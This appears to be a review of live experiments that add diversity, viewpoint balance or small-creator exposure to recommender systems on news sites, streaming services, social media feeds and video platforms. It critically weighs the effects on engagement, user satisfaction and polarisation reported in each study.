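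The users also differed. The 10,000 were mostly active users with several recorded interactions, while the live test included everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as another reason for the gap. It could also explain why the diversity score rose by less in live use. Almost anything is new to somebody with a short history, so even the existing recommender scored 3.13 with live users, compared with 2.76 in the records, which left less room for improvement. The researchers didn't report clicks separately for active and inactive users, so it isn't clear which group disliked the varied lists more.

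### Balancing a newsletter

Some diversity rules seem to have little or no downside. Holzleitner and colleagues summarise a ten-day test in 2019 at a Dutch financial newspaper, with about 1,100 readers. Giving recent articles more weight also made the newspaper's recommendations more diverse, without significantly changing their accuracy.

Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, tested a rule about the mix of a whole newsletter. They used POPROX, a research platform that sends American readers a daily selection of Associated Press articles. For five weeks in May and June 2025, 120 readers received newsletters whose top ten articles depended on their group:

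- For 40 readers, the software matched the mix of topics to what each person had clicked on before.
- For another 40, it also matched the balance of domestic and world news to what the Associated Press had published that day.
- For the last 40, it followed both rules, and a language model rewrote some headlines and summaries to connect the articles with the reader's interests.

Sun and colleagues measured how far the shares of domestic and world news in each reader's newsletters differed from those in the agency's output. With the locality rule, this gap was about 97% smaller than in the group without it. The same gap for the articles people clicked on was about 93% smaller, so readers did not just skip the added articles, as pass Culture's users may have done.

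There was no significant change in clicks, but the study was too small to rule one out. The analysis covers only the 67 of 120 readers who clicked on anything. Their odds of a click were 1.5 times as high with the locality rule as without it, with a p-value of 0.36. This implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.6, so the true effect could be a large gain or a loss about as bad as pass Culture's. The comparison group already had a rule about topics, so the study measured only the effect of adding a geographical balance, not the effect of the topic rule.

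Readers in the balanced groups relied more on familiar topics when choosing what to open. Each standard-deviation increase in a reader's past interest in a topic raised the odds of a click by 21% to 28% more than it did in the comparison group. Someone interested in health might read about a hospital in Kenya instead of one in Ohio. If so, a platform can broaden one dimension of the news with little loss of user satisfaction by leaving another unchanged. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest the same for opposing viewpoints.

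Rewriting the headlines did not make reading any more balanced than the locality rule already had. Rewrites that linked an article to a particular story the reader had opened before raised the odds of a click by 42%, but the software found a suitable earlier story for only one article in ten.

### Letting users choose

In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) tested a film recommender that keeps each person's viewing history on their own device. The trial ran for 53 days with 22 participants and 8,807 titles. Participants could switch at any time between a standard list and a diversity mode, which drew 60% of its list from varied genres and 40% from their predicted favourites. They clicked on 65.37% of recommendations in standard mode and 62.07% in diversity mode.

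The data hardly support Slokom and Bellogin's firm conclusion that people prefer personalisation and that variety works best as an option. They logged 1,867 recommendations. If these were split evenly between the modes, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 points, more than the 3.3 points they observed. The margin would be even wider because the clicks came from only 22 people.

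Participants also chose when to use each mode. They might have turned on the diversity mode after running out of appealing suggestions, when they would have clicked less anyway. Or they might have turned it on when they were in the mood to explore, which would make the mode look better than it is. Even if the 5% relative loss is accurate, it is small for a list with so much unfamiliar material. The average satisfaction rating of 3.93 out of 5 covers the whole system, so it doesn't show which mode people liked better.

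In *More of the Same?*, a small experiment by Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, clicks suggested a loss of satisfaction that people's own ratings didn't show. The researchers paid 166 people to save at least five news articles in one session and return two days later. About half then got a feed in which 70% of articles resembled the ones they had saved, and the rest got one in which only 30% did. People clicked on fewer articles in the second session, mainly in the less familiar feed, but those with the familiar feed didn't rate the recommendations or the articles they had chosen any higher.

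### Personalisation with editors in charge

Several larger experiments measured variety while comparing more personalised recommendations with less personalised ones. Their results show how variety changes when a platform gets better at predicting tastes. They did not test a rule that requires variety, so they don't measure how such a rule affects user satisfaction.

At the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, editors place the first four articles and a few others on the mobile front page, and they decide which articles are eligible for the remaining places. Software orders the rest. It used to rank them by popularity, recency and past click-through rate, with popularity counting for half of the score. Holzleitner and colleagues compared this with a version in which predicted personal interest made up 20% of the score and popularity 40%, in a 34-day live test that began in November 2023 with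 about 58,000 subscribers.

The click-through rate rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, a relative increase of 14.6%. (The newspaper counts an article as displayed only if it appears on the reader's screen, which is partly why these rates are so high.) Most of the increase came from readers seeing 11.7% fewer articles, since they clicked on only 1.2% more. Holzleitner and colleagues think that readers found what they wanted sooner. That seems more likely than readers losing interest sooner, because the average time spent on an article rose slightly, from 103 to 105 seconds, and the share of clicked articles that readers left almost at once stayed at 1.5%.

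Articles on display and clicks also became slightly more evenly spread across the newspaper's sections. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for articles on display and from 0.552 to 0.542 for clicks. On an average day, readers together opened 93.8% of the articles on display, up from 90.2%. Some of this change could come from the lower weight on popularity, which by itself would make the page less concentrated.

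These are all totals across the readership, so they don't show whether each person's reading became more varied. It may not have, because personalised recommendations reduced the variety of what people read in an earlier field experiment at a major German news outlet, described in *The Editor and the Algorithm*. The Norwegian and German results therefore don't necessarily conflict.

### Narrower listeners, broader audiences

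In the 2019 Spotify podcast experiment mentioned at the start, each listener's choices became less varied, but the choices of the audience as a whole became more varied. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, each subscriber saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. One group got the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. The other got podcasts that a model picked based on the music they listened to.

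Personalisation led 36% more people to try a podcast and increased streams by 29%. The 11.5% fall in individual variety reported earlier covers only people who listened to at least one podcast.

The effect of personalisation on variety depends on which people are counted. Across everyone in the experiment, including people who never played a podcast, average variety rose by 21%. A person who listens to nothing has a variety of zero, and personalisation turned many such people into listeners. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened to podcasts under either version. In this group, variety fell by 11.3% and the number of podcasts played fell slightly, so the whole increase in streams came from new listeners.

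These effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Two weeks of narrower suggestions apparently didn't change people's tastes for long, but the experiment was too short to show what years of them would do. Holtz and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of Spotify data in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service. That analysis was observational, so something other than variety may have kept them. If variety did keep them, a platform that narrowed its recommendations could gain streams in a two-week test but lose subscribers later.

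### Better predictions at Netflix

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report an experiment with about 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The other got every improvement Netflix introduced during those two months. None had a target for variety or aimed to promote less popular titles.

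Even so, recommendations became less concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from each title's share of all recommendations, fell by 5.7%, and the same index for what people played fell by 1.2%. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%. Individual viewing did not seem to narrow, at least by a simple count, since the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%. The study doesn't report whether those titles came from more genres or fewer.

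Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests hits when it has too little information about who would like a less famous title. Better predictions reduce these errors. If that is right, some of the earlier concentration on hits did not reflect what viewers wanted, and reducing it did not make them less satisfied. People finished 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, though the average title was about as well liked as before.

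The extra attention went mostly to moderately popular titles. The top 5% of titles lost some of their share, and the bottom half gained almost nothing, probably because so few people watch those titles that the system still can't predict who would enjoy them. A platform that wants to support its smallest creators can't rely on better prediction and would need something like an exposure floor. This experiment doesn't show how much a floor would reduce user satisfaction.

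Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, come closer to answering that question, but they use a simulation. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data from about 2 million American subscribers and some 7,000 titles, then used it to predict what would happen under three other recommenders. They checked the model against a real experiment that had promoted some kinds of title at the expense of others, and the predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

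| Recommender replacing the current one | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing (Herfindahl-Hirschman index) |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, an older method of personalisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. The random recommender gives every title the same chance of being recommended, a crude form of equal exposure. It lowers engagement by 16% but makes viewing only slightly less concentrated, presumably because people still search for the hits. Where users can easily find what they want by other means, equal exposure in recommendations may still leave audiences very unequal.

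The real loss could be larger, because the model assumes people would keep trusting recommendations as much as they do now. After a few weeks of random suggestions, they might stop looking at them. On the other hand, a sensible fairness policy would not choose titles at random for each person. In the model, recommending a title to the users Netflix's system picks for it raises their chance of watching it about seven times as much as recommending it to an average user does. A policy that guaranteed a title some exposure but let the system choose the audience could therefore bring it far more viewers with the same number of recommendations.

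## Live experiments with political viewpoints in social media feeds

News sites and entertainment apps add variety mainly to please people or broaden their habits. On social media, researchers have mostly changed political feeds in the hope that opponents will dislike each other less. They have tried showing more from the other side, promoting posts that both sides value, and removing hostile posts. Only the first is viewpoint diversity in the strict sense. A feed without hostile posts can still be entirely left-wing, and a post that both sides value, such as one thanking local firefighters, may express no political view.

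These experiments usually measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards supporters of their own party and supporters of the other party. Someone who rates their own side 75 out of 100 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40.

### Fewer posts from one's own side

The most direct test of viewpoint diversity ran on Facebook for three months around the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 23,377 users, with equal odds, to keep their usual feed or get a changed one. The changed feed demoted all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's predicted political leaning, including posts that weren't about politics.

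| Source of the posts people saw | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Same leaning as the user | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |

Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly (estimated change −0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.004). People saw about 255 posts a day instead of 267. Compared with people who had the usual feed, they were less likely to react to each opposing post and more likely to react to each like-minded one. The software may have dropped the least appealing like-minded posts and replaced them with opposing posts of only moderate interest, which would explain both differences.

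The changed feed had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, even though the study was large enough to detect a change in polarisation of about 0.02 standard deviations.

The Facebook experiment may have only slightly increased people's exposure to opposing politics. Based on the percentages, people saw roughly 71 posts a day from opposing sources instead of 55. Politics made up about 7% of the typical American user's feed, and at that rate the 16 extra posts would include about one political post a day. The experiment is good evidence that Facebook could cut like-minded content by a third without people spending less time there, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a feed with a lot of opposing political argument.

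### Ranking by what both sides value

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who normally disagree. X uses the idea in Community Notes, where users write corrections to posts, and Meta has used it to rank comments. One version scores each post by the lower of the two sides' ratings. Suppose Democrats would rate an attack on a Republican senator 5 out of 5 and Republicans would rate it 1, while both would give 3 to a post about waiting times at veterans' hospitals. Both posts average 3, but the hospital post ranks higher because its lower rating is 3, compared with 1 for the attack.

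Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this and four other rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants used these sites on a computer with a browser extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the text of the first 50 or so posts to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back in their original order. The five rankings worked as follows:

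- Constructive language: classifiers scored each post and comment for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the average of the six scores set the order.
- Constructive minus hostile language: the same average, minus scores for fearmongering, stereotyping, moral outrage, insults, threats and the like.
- Approval from both sides: a language model predicted how valuable and interesting an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. Posts that scored at least 3 out of 5 with both replaced the political posts in the feed, and the software added more if politics made up less than 15%.
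- Challenging stereotypes: the most political fifth of the feed gave way to posts that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts alternated.
- Added news: up to 15% of the feed came from 95 reliable news outlets, a quarter of it from the left, half from the centre and a quarter from the right.

Challenging stereotypes and adding news come closest to viewpoint diversity. But the news ranking didn't guarantee each user a diverse selection, because the software then picked stories on topics the user had seen before and didn't check that the selection was still politically balanced. The two language-based rankings only reordered posts the platform had already chosen, though they moved them a lot, by about 15 places in a list of 50. They also gave a compassionate post from the user's own side as much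 weight as one from the other side.

### What the rankings did to time, experience and polarisation

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap on the 100-point scale narrowed by about 1.5 points. An index of people's experience on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations. In the table, polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes a day, and actions are daily likes, comments, shares and similar activity across all three platforms. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

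| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive language | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | +0.05 |
| Constructive minus hostile | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | +0.19 |
| Approval from both sides | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.55* |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.64* |
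| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

Stray and colleagues report that, averaged over all five rankings, daily active time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. But these figures are almost identical to the results for the two language-based rankings alone. A plain average of the five gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The statistical method probably explains the difference. It compared people who were equally far into the experiment on the same date, and the control group's time was counted from September, when the language-based rankings began. The other three rankings began in October, so they had hardly any matching controls. The figures for individual rankings don't have this problem.

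Participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the small reported changes in time amount to −7%, +11% and −11%. They largely cancel out, and total time fell by about 2%. The gain on X came from its regular users. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the gain disappeared and total time fell significantly.

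Engagement was a poor guide to how people felt about the new feeds. Favoring posts that challenged stereotypes raised the number of actions by 11%, but reported experience fell almost as much as it did with added news. Favoring posts approved by both sides lowered actions by 9% and time on X by 17%, but hardly changed reported experience. A platform manager who looked only at likes, comments and shares would have kept the stereotype ranking and dropped the approval ranking. Adding news had almost no effect on actions, but it lowered reported experience the most of the five.

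Even there, the loss is small, enough to move a typical user from the middle of the control group to about the 47th percentile. It also may not be purely a loss of satisfaction. The index is based on whether people said that, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others on each platform, learnt something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. People shown more news may well see more content they consider bad for the world, even if they are glad to know about it.

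Stray and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the fall in reported experience: negative news is upsetting, people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and the software may have removed political posts people valued. Removed posts can't explain the result for added news, which removed nothing, and the approval ranking replaced political posts without a significant loss. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post about the results, adds that the team had no proper chance to test the rankings on users first. If that was the cause, a platform could probably reduce the loss with ordinary product work. Democrats accounted for most of the fall.

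### What the pooled result can support

Stray and colleagues planned in advance to pool the results from the five rankings, because their main question was whether informed researchers can reduce polarisation by changing existing algorithms. The pooled result supports the claim that such changes reduce polarisation slightly, on average. Only two of the rankings had a significant effect on polarisation, and the experiment was too small to show which of the five works best.

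The size of the effect is also fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for polarisation runs from a fall of about 0.05 standard deviations to almost no change. The 1.5-point change on the 100-point scale is not significant at the 5% level on its own. The researchers had also registered ten main outcomes, and if ten independent outcomes were all unaffected, the chance of at least one significant result would be 40%. The evidence for a fall in reported experience (p < 0.01) is stronger than the evidence for a fall in polarisation (p < 0.05).

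All five estimates for polarisation are in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because all five groups are compared with the same control group. If people in the control group happened to become slightly more hostile for unrelated reasons, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarisation.

Social trust rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly. People also didn't know more about the news, even those who had extra news in their feeds for months.

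### People who left, phones and creators

About 17,100 people installed the extension, and the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Nobody's feed changed during their first two weeks, so these requirements can't have favoured any ranking. But the people who met them were unusually patient, and made up about 3.7% of those who started the recruitment questionnaire.

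Later departures are a bigger concern. By 10 January, 5,294 people still had the extension, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People who hated the new feed could get the old one back by uninstalling the extension, which also removed them from the data. On a real platform, they would have to put up with the feed or leave. The groups completed surveys at similar rates, so there is no sign that any ranking drove away many more people than the others. Still, the experiment could underestimate how much satisfaction fell among those who disliked the changes most.

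The extension didn't work on phones, where most social media use happens. Participants had to do at least 30% of their browsing on a computer, so for some of them up to 70% of what they saw was unchanged. Stray and colleagues expect polarisation to fall more if a platform changed its feeds everywhere. By the same reasoning, reported experience would also fall more. Some of the time lost on Facebook may have moved to the phone app, in which case Facebook lost less time than the study measured.

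Creators had no reason to change what they posted, because a few thousand readers hardly affect anyone's audience. If a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists might write more of them, and Stray and colleagues think this could matter more than the direct effect on readers. They may be right, but creators could also learn to imitate the wording that classifiers score highly, for instance by putting an attack inside a touching personal story. A test on part of a platform's audience can't settle this, however long it runs, unless creators reach enough of their audience through the new ranking for it to influence what they post.

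### Removing hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted hostility rather than the mix of viewpoints. The experiment on X involved 1,256 participants over ten days in the summer of 2024, with changed feeds for the last seven. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

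Moving the flagged posts far down the feed reduced how often people saw them by 91%. Feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.5 points in the six-month experiment, because Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between the parties, which narrowed partly because people cooled towards their own side. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the ten-day effect lasts.

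The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts. In the version that *Science* published in 2025, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly higher share of them, as ScienceBlog reported. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also calls the loss of engagement slight. While using the site, these people felt less angry (by 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by 4). They felt no calmer or more excited, and the differences in mood were gone by the final survey. So they don't seem to have spent less time on X because the experience was worse, although Piccardi and colleagues measured emotions rather than satisfaction.

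Engagement also fell in a longer experiment, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). Hiding toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks led people to spend less time there and see fewer advertisements. But in the six-month experiment, the ranking that promoted constructive language and demoted hostile language increased time spent on X by 16%. Hiding a post leaves less to read, whereas reordering replaces it with another, which may have been better than the one X had chosen. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same ranking reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit. The researchers say they don't know why the platforms differ.

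### Switching the algorithm off

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Comparing it with an algorithmic feed shows how much engagement a platform gains from predicting preferences, although a chronological feed isn't a diversity policy. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023.

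Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among those who had used the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which wasn't quite significant. Neither switch significantly changed well-being or affective polarisation.

People who switched the algorithm on moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of political opinions, which covered policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. They also started to follow more conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, and their opinions did not change. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also differ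 in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

If followed accounts do explain the pattern, tests on established users probably understate what a different ranking would do over many years, because an older ranking partly shaped which friends and accounts those users have on their lists. This could be another reason why Nyhan and colleagues found no effect on attitudes.

The algorithm also showed Democrats more varied viewpoints than the chronological feed did. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in their algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological feed. Posts from the accounts people follow can be more one-sided than those selected by an algorithm built for engagement, so switching to a chronological feed may reduce diversity.

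### Whether hearing from opponents backfires

People who see more posts from the other political side might become more committed to their existing views. They may mentally argue against each post, or take the most irritating examples as typical. The simple opinion model described earlier leaves out this possibility because it assumes that people always move towards what they see. If exposure does strengthen existing views, a viewpoint policy could both annoy users and worsen polarisation.

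Piccardi and colleagues cite two earlier field experiments that had opposite results. Bail and colleagues (2018) found that exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. Levy (2021) found that Facebook users who subscribed to news outlets with opposing political views became less polarised, by about one point out of 100.

The newer results are mostly reassuring. Nyhan and colleagues raised the share of opposing sources by a third and found no hardening of attitudes, either overall or in any of 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with more extreme views. In the six-month experiment, adding news from across the spectrum reduced polarisation. For posts that challenged stereotypes, the confidence interval for the change in polarisation runs from a fall of 0.06 standard deviations to a rise of 0.02, so any backfire was probably small. One result hints at a problem,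 as people who saw those posts came to see the other party as more supportive of violence, by 0.07 standard deviations. But the effect wasn't significant at the 5% level, and with five rankings and eight survey outcomes, a few such results would be expected by chance.

The evidence that opposing views annoy people is stronger than the evidence that they polarise them. People reacted to a smaller share of opposing posts on Facebook, and the two rankings closest to viewpoint diversity had the largest losses in reported experience. A platform that shows more opposing views should expect a small loss in reported experience, though it could decide that the loss is worth it.

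These reassuring results come from exposure to fairly polite opposing content. The news came from reliable outlets, and the stereotype ranking filtered out strongly partisan posts and those most likely to provoke outrage. Piccardi and colleagues also reversed their main test by adding hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics. Feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.5 points, so people can become more hostile without hearing from an opponent. None of these newer experiments added hostile posts from the other side, which seem most likely to backfire.

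Guaranteeing opposing views a minimum share of each feed could backfire. If a platform set that minimum at 20% and chose the posts by predicted engagement, much of the share might go to activists. In the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected, X's algorithm cut news organisations' share from 27% to 11% and raised political activists' share from 22% to 27%. To avoid the backfire, a manager who wants viewpoint diversity would probably need a second rule about tone or source.

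## Live experiments with exposure for smaller creators

Video platforms have run live experiments that shift attention between creators with many followers and creators with few. In the experiments with published figures, total watch time changed by less than 1.5%, and uploads rose by a few per cent. Only one intervention, a scheme at Kuaishou to find an initial audience for every new video, resembles an exposure floor. The others didn't guarantee any group a minimum share of exposure, so they aren't fairness policies, but they give some idea of how viewers and creators would respond to one.

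### Hiding some of the biggest creators

*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-day experiment in January 2021 on a large video-sharing network referred to as Platform V. The platform classed about 0.3% of its creators as highly popular, based on their followers. It chose a random 15% of these creators and removed their videos from the recommendations of 10% of users. Another 10% of users kept their usual recommendations. Both groups still had personalized feeds, so when a popular creator's video was removed, the user got the next video on their own list.

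The data covered 100,000 of these users, who had all watched and uploaded at least one video in the previous month. The average popularity of the creators recommended to them fell by 25.64%. The users spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Based on the standard errors, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.9% to 1.8% for the drop in watch time and 1.4% to 4.0% for the increase in uploads. Videos from the two groups attracted similar numbers of likes, comments and shares over the next two years, so there is no sign that the extra uploads were worse.

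People may have uploaded more because they had more time, or because a feed with fewer stars made success look more achievable. The experiment can't separate these explanations. People who felt inspired to film something may also have had less time to watch. If so, part of the 1.34% was not a loss of satisfaction.

The test measured the effect of shifting some attention from the most popular creators to somewhat less popular ones, so it doesn't show what would happen if small creators received more. Before the change, the typical recommended creator was at the 99th percentile of popularity among all available videos. A creator with a quarter fewer followers is probably still well known.

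### Weighing lost watch time against extra videos

To judge whether the trade was worthwhile, Zeng and colleagues built a model in which each user divides a fixed amount of free time between watching, making videos and everything else. The user chooses the mix with the highest utility:

utility = A × ln(watch time + 1) + B × videos uploaded + time for everything else

A rises with the popularity of the recommended creators. B falls as those creators become more popular relative to the user, so a feed of popular creators discourages someone with 50 followers more than someone with 50,000. Each additional video takes more time to make than the one before.

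The researchers fitted this model to the experiment's data, which sorted users into four types, and then looked for the popularity level that maximises

platform value = total watch time + w × total uploads

Here w is the value of one upload in units of watch time. Platform V's own figure is confidential.

| Strategy | Best popularity level, as a percentile of videos on offer | Platform value |
|---|---|---|
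| Count only watch time | 99th for everyone | 1.00 |
| Count uploads too, same level for everyone | 94th for everyone | 1.05 |
| Count uploads too, one level per type of user | 71st, 98th, 98th and 99th | 1.07 |

The 71st percentile is for the third of users whom popular creators discourage most.

The result depends on w, because a platform that put no value on uploads would always recommend the biggest creators. Since 1.34 is about half of 2.71, hiding the biggest creators was a net gain among these users if the platform valued all their uploads at more than about half as much as all their watching.

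But the sample makes the policy look better than it would be across the platform. Users like these account for about 90% of videos but only 30% of watch time. If everyone else also watched 1.34% less, the total loss would be more than three times as large, while the gain in uploads would hardly change. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that most people are less active than the users in the sample and would probably be better off with the most popular videos.

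The model also has to extrapolate far beyond the experiment, which reduced popularity by only a quarter. Creators at the 71st percentile probably have a tiny fraction of the followers that creators at the 99th do. Even for the experiment it was fitted to, the model predicted a 1.89% loss of watch time and a 3.54% gain in uploads, both larger than the measured effects. As the researchers estimated the model, uploads depend on how users compare themselves with the creators they see, not on the time they save by watching less. If users actually uploaded more because they had more spare time, the advice for that third of users could be badly wrong.

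### Removing half of small creators' videos

*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang) analyses two experiments that a short-video platform in Asia ran in 2022. It defines small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of creators on the platform.

In December, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from the pool of candidates for 4.5 million viewers. Another 9.1 million kept the full pool. Watch time was 0.33% higher with the smaller pool, probably because small creators' videos hold attention less well. Of their views, 15.7% reached at least 90% of the video, compared with 36.0% for other creators.

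The evidence for an average gain is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.6%, and the treated group had already watched 0.25% more in the week before the experiment. That earlier gap was not significant (p = 0.10), but if it carried over, most of the 0.33% gain reflects who was in the group rather than what the platform showed them.

In either case, keeping those videos in the pool seems to reduce watch time by well under 1%. All the exposure that small creators get could reduce it by more, because the recommender could replace a removed video with another from a small creator.

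If the gain is real, the original ranking was not maximising watch time. The recommender may have overrated small creators' videos, or the platform may already have been promoting them on purpose.

The average combines active and less active viewers. The platform classed viewers as active based on how many videos they had watched in the previous week. Active viewers were only 1.8% of the total but accounted for 42% of watch time. When half of small creators' videos disappeared, less active viewers watched more and active viewers watched less. The difference between the two groups was significant at the 5% level. But active viewers' watch time fell by only about 0.1%, and judging by the standard errors, that fall was not significant on its own.

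Hu and colleagues suggest that active viewers care more about variety, which small creators provide by covering a wider range of topics. This is plausible, although the number of categories that active viewers watched fell by only about 0.2%. They recommend showing small creators more to active viewers and less to everyone else. They have not tested this strategy, which relies heavily on a difference that was barely statistically significant.

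### Boosting small creators

The platform's other experiment, over two weeks in March and April 2022, raised the ranking of videos from 480,048 small creators and made no change for another 480,353. The boosted creators got 265.65% more exposure. They uploaded 5.87% more videos, replied to comments more often and gained almost four times as many new followers. Likes and comments per view did not change significantly.

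Output increased much less than exposure. If the response is proportional, doubling a creator's exposure raises output by about 3%. The mathematical models of creators who leave or make less depend on this kind of estimate. Here it suggests that most small creators' output is not very sensitive to the size of their audience within two weeks, but it doesn't show how many would eventually give up without an audience.

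The boost also did little to make small creators more equal to one another. The roughly 1% of them who already had many views before the experiment gained between 40% and 50% of all the extra followers. Hu and colleagues advise platforms to concentrate on such creators because they responded more strongly. Each of them did add more videos than the other creators, but this raised their output by only about 3%, compared with 6% for the rest. The advice might therefore suit a platform that wants to find future stars better than one that wants to treat small creators fairly.

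These results fit reasonably well with those from Platform V, where people also watched slightly more when popular creators took up more of the feed. On Platform V, people uploaded more because of whose videos they saw, and their own follower numbers did not change, whereas creators in Hu and colleagues' experiment uploaded more because more people saw their videos. A policy that favoured smaller creators would have both effects, so the two increases in uploads might add up.

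The two studies' results for active users do not necessarily conflict, because the studies looked at different groups. The active users on Platform V were people who upload videos, and they watched less without some of the stars. Those in the other study were people who watch a great many videos, and they seemed to watch less without some of the small creators. Somebody who spends hours a day on an app could also miss both kinds of creator.

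### An initial audience for every new video

Kuaishou's scheme looks for the best 200 users for each new video, whereas a recommender usually looks for the best videos for each user. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scheme works on the short-video app Kwai, where people upload more than 4 million videos a day.

The software chooses from users who will probably open the app the next day and assigns each of them at most ten videos. It gives likes and comments more weight than watch time because creators can see likes and comments. When a chosen user opens the app, the software raises the normal scores of the assigned videos. Together, these videos take up 2% of all exposure.

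A new video may not reach its target of 200 people, because about 82% of the chosen users turn up and a boosted video can still lose its place to a better match. The target is therefore a soft constraint, but it is the same for every new video, whoever made it.

Over a 21-day test, the number of creators who posted on a given day rose gradually to 2.9% above the comparison group. Chen and colleagues also counted how many new videos reached 1,000 views. Each of five successive versions raised this number, by about 26% in total if the gains multiply. Since 200 chosen viewers can't produce 1,000 views, the ordinary recommender must have recommended many of these videos afterwards. Some had apparently lacked an audience because the system had too little data on them rather than because people disliked them.

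Chen and colleagues say that neither watch time nor the number of daily users fell, but they give no figures. A loss would be hard to detect anyway, because if people watched the assigned videos 10% less than the ones they replaced, total watch time would fall by only 0.2%.

### Correcting for familiarity

YouTube has launched a correction that favours channels a viewer doesn't know, whatever their size. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, start from the observation that people give familiar content higher ratings, which a model then learns to predict. The correction divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos with the same amount of past contact:

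corrected score = predicted rating / expected rating given past contact

Past contact covers signals such as how often and how recently someone has watched a channel. Suppose predictions average 0.80 for channels a viewer watches often and 0.50 for channels they have never watched. A video from an often-watched channel with a prediction of 0.84 gets a corrected score of 1.05 (0.84 / 0.80). A video from a never-watched channel with a prediction of 0.60 gets 1.20 (0.60 / 0.50) and moves ahead, unless other signals in the final ranking outweigh the difference.

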